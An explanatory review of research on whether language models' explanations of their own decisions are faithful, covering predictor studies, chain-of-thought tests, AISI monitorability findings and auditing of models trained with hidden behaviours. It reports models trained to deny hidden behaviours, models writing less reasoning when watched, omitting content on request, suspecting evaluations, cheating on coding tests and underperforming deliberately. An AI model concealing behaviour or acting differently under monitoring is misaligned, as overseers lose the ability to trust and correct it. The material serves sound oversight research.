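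Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 6.0% on the moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model may not always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations. For gemma-3-27B-it, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, so for both models most of the shortfall is due to something other than this variation.

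Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one example, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

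The stated principle implies going straight both times, so it can't fully explain both decisions. A preference for sparing women would fit both. But the researchers took only one answer per question, so these two answers alone don't rule out a model whose choice varies from one run to the next. Repeating both questions many times would show whether the pattern is stable.

### Self-knowledge or a good summary

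A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The comparison covered the three best models in each family:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
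| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, and that their explanations contain information nobody could derive from the models' inputs and outputs.

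The table also shows that the other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore not specific to the model that made the decision, and may have been general knowledge, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease.

The remaining advantage is real, but it could have more than one source. The substitute explanation came from another model explaining its own answer, which happened to match the original model's. That other model had not studied the original model's decisions, so the comparison doesn't show what an outsider could learn from a long record of them. An explainer trained on thousands of those decisions, like the bank's second program, might do as well as the original model itself.

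A model could also have an advantage in explaining its own decisions without observing anything about the particular decision. Suppose training gave it the belief that cholesterol matters more than age. It will tend to give weight to cholesterol when it diagnoses patients, and to write about cholesterol when asked what matters. Its explanation would then predict its decisions better than an explanation from a model with different beliefs would. This would be a weaker kind of self-knowledge than being able to report the steps that led to one diagnosis.

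Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could also come from a reasoning model reading its own chain of thought before it explains itself. They point out that the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, still had an advantage, though at 1.7 points it was the smallest of the five.

So the study is good evidence that these explanations carry information about behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the models produce them. It also tested models in situations where they had no clear reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open how the results would change if a model tried to hide its reasoning. Researchers have trained models to give false explanations to find out what tests can detect.

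*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) limits its claims to behaviour. It studied what ten models claimed about missing information. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster, and had to name the film's genres and predict what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item and compared the model's new answer with its prediction.

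In the median case, the answer changed for 70.1% of films. In each of the four tasks, the median rate of change that models predicted was at most 9.6%. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two they never changed.

Part of this gap is explained by the prompt, which included a sentence saying that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing item would add nothing. Removing that sentence for two of the models raised the median predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. However, the models still underestimated the changes in 52 of 64 settings across four alternative wordings.

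Javadov and colleagues say they make no claim about internal computation, and cite Parcalabescu and Frank's argument. Their finding doesn't need such a claim, because "My answer would stay the same" is a statement about behaviour, and the experiment refuted it directly.

### When the written reasoning is part of the mechanism

Unlike most other explanations, a chain of thought is part of the model's input when the model produces its answer. The text can therefore affect the answer, and a tester who can edit the text can check whether it does.

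In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' chains of thought affect their answers by cutting the chains short, inserting mistakes, rewording them or replacing them with dots. Suppose a model has written that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and the tester changes the 6 to an 8. If the final answer becomes 8, the written line affected it. This confirms a limited claim about mechanism, as it does when a program's output changes after one feature changes. If the answer is still 6, the model didn't simply copy it from that line, and may have worked it out again from the question.

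Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought's influence on the answer varied a lot between tasks. Even where that influence is strong, the chain of thought may leave something out, because information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* counts reasoning as faithful only if the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought. If a planted cue changes the answer while the chain of thought stays nearly the same, the cue has influenced the answer directly.

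*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to models that control robots, using driving as its example. The model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then outputs a path for the car. The researchers call the model mechanistically faithful if the camera images affect the path only through these written steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images had led the model to stay in its lane.

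Checking this requires many controlled edits, so they use a substitute that needs only the images, the written steps and the path. It compares five pairs of stages, such as the justification and the path. For an earlier stage $u$ and a later stage $v$, $R(u,v)$ is 1 if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 if it isn't. The score is the product

$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so a single inconsistency makes it zero. Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model always has a score of 1. They also note that the reverse is false, because a model can write perfectly consistent steps while it computes the path by a route that bypasses them.

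Even the first half of this result depends on the assumption that when one step causes the next, the two also make sense together. But a model could write "pedestrian ahead, so speed up" and then speed up because of what it wrote. Its steps would be inconsistent, yet they would describe its process accurately. Inconsistency can therefore be a sign of bad reasoning as well as of a false explanation.

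Foutter and colleagues also compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after a stage of training that rewarded good driving. The paths often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that some of the improvement did not come through the text, although the researchers didn't edit the reasoning in this comparison.

### Hard problems without visible reasoning

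If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must be part of the computation. This gives people a reason, independent of consistency tests, to rely on the chain of thought for such problems, but models can solve more and more problems without writing out steps.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

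One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. Researchers gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that they improve at this when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect.

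A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still use the one it writes, but a tester can't assume that it did just because the problem looks hard. The assumption is safe only for problems the model can't solve without one, and identifying those problems takes a separate test.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without such instructions. Still, if a model can omit a topic when asked, the topic's absence from a chain of thought is weaker evidence that it played no part in the answer.

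Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Explanations collected under these conditions may not resemble the ones users get.

Outside testers may not see a model's reasoning. According to Astra's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the interface AISI used did not consistently provide even summaries of the model's reasoning. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

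## Experiments on models trained to follow a known rule

When an explanation fails a deletion test or a cue test, either the explanation or the test could be at fault. It is hard to tell which for an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a decision rule, training a model until it follows the rule, and then seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know the rule can work it out. Since the researchers know the rule, they can grade the model's explanation and the auditor's methods.

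Matuszek and colleagues had even more control over their networks because they set every weight by hand, but those networks can't generate descriptions of their decisions as a trained language model can. Researchers can also decide in advance whether the language model's descriptions will be true.

### How Pando works

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no about cases described by ten fields. In one scenario, the model recommends whether to buy a car, and the fields include its brand, colour, price and fuel economy. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and violating a safety policy.

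Each copy learned a different decision tree, a rule that checks one field, then another, until it reaches an answer. The tree's depth is the number of checks, from one to four. Zhong and colleagues trained each copy on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it matched its tree's answers on more than 95% of new cases.

The copies were split into three groups of 240. One group learned only to answer. Another learned to add a true reason, naming the fields that led to the answer. The third learned to add a reason taken from an unrelated tree that used none of the same fields. Models in the third group still answered by the real rule, so they confidently cited fields that had played no part in their answers.

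This kind of experiment works only if the rule is in the model's weights. If Pando had put the rule in the prompt, a tool for looking inside the model could have succeeded just by finding the instruction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does put its rule in the prompt, as an instruction to classify a medical note as urgent if it contains a code word.

The auditor is also an AI agent. It receives ten randomly chosen cases with the trained model's answers, plus at most one other source of information. GPT-5.1 writes a guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that guess to 90 more cases. The agent's accuracy is the share of those 90 cases in which GPT-4.1's answer matches the trained model's. Always giving the more common answer from the ten examples scores about 48%.

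One possible extra source is the model's own explanation. To get it, the researchers start the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let the model write the next ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The other sources are tools that read the model's internals.

### What true and false explanations were worth

These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Source added to the ten examples | Models trained without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
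|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, with a tree-voting program instead of the agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

True explanations raised the agent's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, more than any internal tool did. False ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, but that drop is within the margin of error, since each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about 2 points either way.

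The fields named in the agent's rules are better evidence that the false explanations misled it. Zhong and colleagues found that it named fields from the false explanations at a rate of 21.8%, compared with the 15.2% they would expect if its mistakes had been spread evenly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named, fell from 64.2% to 56.2% when it had the false explanations.

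This is surprising because the agent had evidence against those explanations. One sentence in the paper describes the agent as reading only the explanation, but according to the methods section and an appendix, it also had the ten examples.

In the simplest case, those examples would nearly always have exposed the problem. Suppose a model recommends every used car and no new ones, but has learned to give reasons from an unrelated tree based on colour. It might recommend one car because it is black and reject the next for the same reason. If half the cars are black, half are used, and the two are unrelated, ten random examples will include such a contradiction about 255 times in 256. Contradictions are less common with deeper trees. An unrelated tree of depth 4 has 16 paths, so many of its reasons would appear only once in ten examples.

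The false explanations cite fields that have nothing to do with the answer, so an agent that followed them completely would have scored about 50%. The agent scored 73.1%, so the examples must have prevented most of the drop in accuracy. But it would have scored slightly higher by ignoring the explanations, and higher still by making full use of the examples.

The last row of the table shows how much more could be learned from the examples. A simple program generated 200,000 random trees, discarded those that disagreed with any of the ten examples, and predicted each new case by a vote of the rest. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, 5.4 points more than the agent that read them. The program was given one advantage, the information that the rule was a tree of depth 4 or less. As with Moore's machines, knowing a limit on the system's complexity made the same observations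 more informative.

The agent's instructions may also have contributed. The agent was asked for a concise rule and told to use Occam's razor, but the shared instructions included no warning that an explanation might be false. An auditor who expected false explanations might have checked each one against the examples first.

### More queries and better ones

Ten examples are enough for a simple rule but not for a complicated one. On the models trained without explanations, the agent given only examples scored 94.4% at depth 1, 83.9% at depth 2, 64.5% at depth 3 and 57.2% at depth 4, where every method scored between 57% and 61%.

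A tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints. If they are equally likely, ten random cases will reach fewer than eight of them on average, and the agent has to guess what happens at the rest. Fifty random cases would reach about 15.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3, 5, 20 and 50 examples. Every method became more accurate with more examples, and the gaps between methods narrowed. With three examples, relevance patching beat examples alone by about 10 points on the models whose explanations were absent or false. With ten, its lead was 4.7 and 3.7 points, respectively. For predicting these models, then, examining their internals partly substituted for having more examples.

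Choosing the questions would probably help much more. Zhong and colleagues did this to confirm which fields each model used. They gave each field in turn 10,000 random values while keeping the other fields fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. This recovered the fields in the planted trees. The test uses only inputs and outputs, and it would have exposed every false explanation in the study.

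An outsider could manage with far fewer queries. If a field affects at least 5% of answers, about 60 pairs of cases that differ only in that field would usually reveal the effect, as with the applicant's sex in a loan audit. Testing all ten fields would therefore take about 600 pairs. Once the tester has found a case where fuel economy changes the answer, they can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. Fuel economy runs from 10 to 60 miles per gallon in Pando, so this takes about six queries.

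Pando's auditor could not do any of this, because it had to work with the random cases it received. Zhong and colleagues asked another AI agent to improve the auditor, and it tried 78 versions over about 25 hours. When it proposed altering the fields to see how the model's output changed, they told it this was against the rules. Its best version beat relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points. Pando therefore tests how well an auditor can interpret a small amount of evidence, and an outsider who can choose inputs freely should do much better on rules this simple.

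### What looking inside added

Only two internal tools, the gradient method and relevance patching, helped consistently. The gradient method measures how sharply the model's preference for yes over no changes with the text of each field. Relevance patching refines this method by changing how the calculation passes back through the network. The two tools raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false.

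The other tools did not reliably improve on examples alone, and none beat them by more than half a point in any group. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer directly into words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, which researchers then label. Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another and the answer.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool could add. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of the tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

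$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ is the amount of information the tool's output gives about the answer beyond what the auditor can get from the examples, the explanation and the new case. If the term is zero, the tool's output can't improve the best possible accuracy.

Seeing $W$ changes the auditor's estimate of the probability that the model will say yes. The proof first shows that the best accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that change. It then uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to limit the average change based on how much information $W$ provides. Even a little information may be useful, since the formula allows accuracy to rise by up to 5 percentage points with 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss.

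The formula measures only information about outputs. If an auditor has already seen the complete table for the two exclusive-or programs, looking inside would show whether the bank runs program A or program B but could not improve any prediction, so the formula gives it a value of zero. The limit therefore does not restrict how much internal access can add to an auditor's knowledge of a mechanism.

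It also assumes that the auditor makes perfect use of the examples, which Pando's agent did not. Some of the gain from internal tools may have come from helping the agent notice patterns it had missed in the examples. On the models with false explanations, relevance patching scored 78.7%, almost the same as the 78.5% from the tree-voting program, which did not use the models' internals.

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned the tools' outputs into an importance score for each field. They did this for 80 of the car models, using the five fields that have only two possible values. Then they measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it:

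| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The logit lens and this version of the autoencoder mostly picked up what the text was about. When a prompt mentions a car's condition, features related to condition become active whether or not the model's decision depends on it. On average, autoencoder features whose labels mentioned condition appeared about 123 times per case when the rule used condition and 110 times when it didn't. Labels mentioning colour never appeared, even in models that decided by colour.

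Turning the outputs into scores may have discarded useful information. The autoencoder's score depends on labels that another program wrote, so a feature that tracked the rule would not add to the score if its label didn't name the field. But the agent saw the fuller outputs and did no better with them.

The tools that worked are also the ones most like an input-output test, since a tester who can edit the fields can measure something like a gradient without looking inside the model. Relevance patching was much better than examples alone at finding the right fields, with an F1 score of 78.4% against 61.6% on the models trained without explanations. The gain in accuracy was smaller because the agent still had to work out the cut-offs and how the fields combined. Knowing the right fields is not enough to determine the rule, and it reveals even less about the steps the model takes.

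### Finding hidden behaviours with different kinds of access

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor a more open task than Pando's, which is small and well defined. They trained 56 versions of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it.

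Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. In an earlier summary of the work, they report that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger version of it. The models still behaved in the same ways, so a model's denial was very weak evidence that it lacked the behaviour.

An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about what it was hiding, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts in unusual formats. One of these tools had the tested model continue raw text outside any conversation, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. This tool didn't need the model's weights, but it required more control over the input than most chat services allow.

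The agent did not improve when it could use the same formats without the second model's help, scoring about 35%. The benefit came from many varied queries, which fits the suggestion that Pando's auditor would have done better if it had chosen its own queries.

Internal tools helped the agent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Its average success rate on these rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. One tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often led models to falsely confess to bad behaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions.

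The most useful kind of access differed between two of the behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with a tool that used varied prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write messages as if it were the user, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

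The comparison is somewhat uneven. Several of the internal tools read the activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The agent also made poor use of what some tools found, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Similarly, Pando's agent let an explanation influence it even when it had examples that contradicted the explanation.

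Later work has narrowed the gap on some models but not others. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a trained model with a reference version to bring out words that training had suppressed. One of its methods made large gains on models trained on documents but almost none on those trained on conversations.

People have also served as auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective related to exploiting its reward system. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast this with another exercise, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

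In Pando, the researchers decided whether each model's explanations would be true. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models only on answers and did not train their explanations. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. They then asked the models to reason step by step and checked how often the reasoning openly relied on the bias when the model gave the biased answer.

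The race bias appeared in 79% of these explanations, the sex bias in 44% and the age bias in 9%. An auditor that could only send prompts found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. So even when training doesn't push a model to hide anything, its explanations can mention one influence and omit another. Some explanations that omit the bias may be accurate, because a model will sometimes choose the "biased" answer for ordinary medical reasons.

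### The rule is known, but the mechanism is not

Planted rules can be simpler than their designers intended. Zhong and colleagues describe each tree as depending on exactly as many fields as its depth. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the car models and found that, for 10 of the 20 trees of depth 2, a single field was enough to reproduce all 100 sampled decisions. A tree of that depth has four endpoints, and two of them are "yes" because the answers had to be roughly balanced. If both are on the same side of the first question, that question alone determines the answer.

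Individual results can also be very noisy. Wang and colleagues ran the same auditing agent five times on one depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages over hundreds of models are much steadier, but a regulator would usually audit one model.

Training a model to follow a rule can also damage it. The Pando models were worse at ordinary conversation than the model they started from. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with a gentler method, and the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens might do better on undamaged models than Pando's results indicate.

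The error can also go in the other direction. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) planted behaviours in 61 models using seven training methods, and found that the method strongly affected how easily tools could detect a behaviour. More realistic training often made detection harder. A tool's success on planted rules is therefore an uncertain guide to its success on behaviour that a model picked up by itself.

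A more basic limit is that the planted rule describes only behaviour. Zhong and colleagues trained each model until its answers matched a decision tree's, and they don't claim that their models contain a decision tree. An auditor who wrote down the tree would predict the model's answers almost perfectly and get full marks, even if the model didn't work through the tree's questions in order.

The same applies to the explanations that count as true. Those models learned from examples that paired each answer with a correct reason, but they could have learned to produce the answers and the reasons separately. To test whether the same internal state produces both, someone would have to change that state and see whether the answer and the reason both change.

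## Measurements inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that when the model was asked how it got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

As long as Claude gets its sums right, no test of its answers can count against the explanation that it adds by the school method, because that method always gives the right sum. But Lindsey and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and had white-box access, found two computations running side by side when Claude added 36 and 59. One used rough sizes, combining a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into a sum ending in 5. Neither is enough alone, but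 together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92.

Claude's explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain things by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. Training did not require Claude's explanation of how it adds to match the way it actually adds.

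### How the tracing works

Researchers can't simply read these steps off the neurons, because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they get around this:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of certain layers of the model, using up to 30 million features. On average, only 235 of these are active at each token.
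2. They label features by looking at the inputs that activate them. For addition, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
3. For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. They discard minor contributions and group similar features by hand.
5. They change the features inside the original model and check whether the effects match the resulting diagram.

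The third step is simple arithmetic. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and its connection to a later feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions.

The fifth step matters most, because the diagram describes the second network and is only indirect evidence of how Claude works. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, most of the last-digit computation disappeared, but the feature for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features didn't affect the last-digit computation. This is good evidence against carrying, since the school method requires adding the ones before finishing the tens.

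The changed answers are harder to interpret. With the 6 suppressed, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But someone who misread the 6 as a 9 and carried the 1 would also answer 98, because 39 + 59 = 98. Suppressing the 9 produced 91, although the sum of 6 and 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude completed a journal citation. To predict the year of volume 36, Claude had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

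The researchers swapped features again to confirm an intermediate step that outputs alone could not establish. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have first worked out that the state is Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento, so the state affected the answer. The diagram also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that ran at the same time, so it is true but incomplete to say that Claude worked out the state first.

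### What the tracing leaves out

The second network only approximates the original. In a test on a smaller model, its largest version predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the two networks match exactly, but they can't interpret these terms. Discarding minor contributions removes about nine-tenths of the diagram's nodes and about a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

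The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another, so the diagram shows what moved but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram showed that Claude chose B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how Claude identified it as correct.

A second network could match the output of every layer in a model and still use a different mechanism, so input-output tests have the same limitation for a single layer as for the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues checked for differences in mechanism by making the same change in both networks. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means exactly the same direction), but the differences grew over the following layers.

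Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. This limited success rate matters most when researchers find no sign of a calculation, because they might have missed it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. The addition result is stronger evidence because the researchers found what Claude did instead of what it claimed.

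Circuit tracing didn't help Pando's auditor predict a model's answers, but that is a different task from finding out how a model reaches them.

### The same answers from two algorithms

Claude is too complicated for anyone to trace completely, so researchers also study small networks that do one task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. Their clock had 59 hours, so there were only 3,481 possible questions. Some networks answered every question correctly but appeared to use different algorithms from one another.

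Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers or a multiple of it. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles of the two input numbers and outputs the number at the resulting angle.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 2, 11 + 3 and 7 + 7 all come to 2, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

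The algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. If they are on opposite sides of the circle, like 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. It got 32.8% of answers right with one circle, 91.4% with three, and all of them with six.

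The two networks give the same answer to every question, but a tester who sees their scores can tell them apart, because only the Pizza network's score for the right answer depends strongly on the distance between $a$ and $b$. As with the bank's linear rule, the score reveals more than the decision. But this test works only if someone has thought of both algorithms, and there may be others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

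The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it used attention. Zhong and colleagues could change one algorithm into the other by gradually strengthening attention, and some networks at intermediate strengths may have combined the two.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two algorithms are versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Together, the remainders from dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

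McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron responds to a group of possible answers spaced regularly around the circle. A prime number like 59 doesn't divide into equal groups, so the groups are approximate, and the neuron responds more strongly to some members than to others. Together, several neurons with different spacings narrow the possible answers to one. If so, the number of different spacings should grow with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and they found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler ones.

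They compare the situation to two programmers writing the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. On this view, Zhong and colleagues could be right about how each network combines two numbers, and McCracken and colleagues about how it narrows down the answer.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim that does conflict with the earlier work, denying that the two designs produce distinct circuits. They studied whole groups of neurons together, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both designs form representations with the same shape.

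Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" depends partly on the level of description. The same question arises for addition in language models, which another group describes as a Clock algorithm working with several remainders at once. Ameisen and colleagues mention this description and consider their own features high- and low-precision versions of that method.

Claude's explanation is still wrong, because Claude said it "carried the 1" and the tracing found a different step. A vaguer explanation, such as "I combined the last digits with the sizes of the numbers", would have been true. Internal evidence can show that an explanation is wrong only if the explanation is as specific as Claude's.

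### Whether a report comes from what it describes

Internal evidence may also help detect grounding, the requirement that the same internal state cause both a model's behaviour and its report about that behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to detect it in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

They trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to make choices for 100 invented characters. One character might choose between hotels that differ in room size, noise level and three other attributes. The researchers gave each character random weights $p_1, \dots, p_5$ for the attributes, and trained the model to pick the option with the higher value of

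$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value for attribute $i$, and $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the ends of that attribute's range. The model received only pairs of options and the right choices, never the weights. The weights were random, so it couldn't infer them from common sense.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state how heavily it weighted each attribute, which they had never trained it to do. Their decision score is the correlation between the weights they planted and the weights that best explain the model's choices. Their self-report score is the correlation between the weights that best explain its choices and the weights it stated.

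The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. After 1,000 steps of training, its decision score was 0.82 but its self-report score was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but none learned to describe their choices accurately when the researchers trained all their layers.

Both scores use only outputs, so an outsider could measure them, but a score of 0.83 doesn't show that the reports are grounded. Suppose one model uses a single set of weights both to choose and to report, while another stores two identical copies and uses one for each task. The two models give the same answers to every question unless someone changes the weights that determine the choices. The first model's reports will then change too, but the second model's will stay the same and become false.

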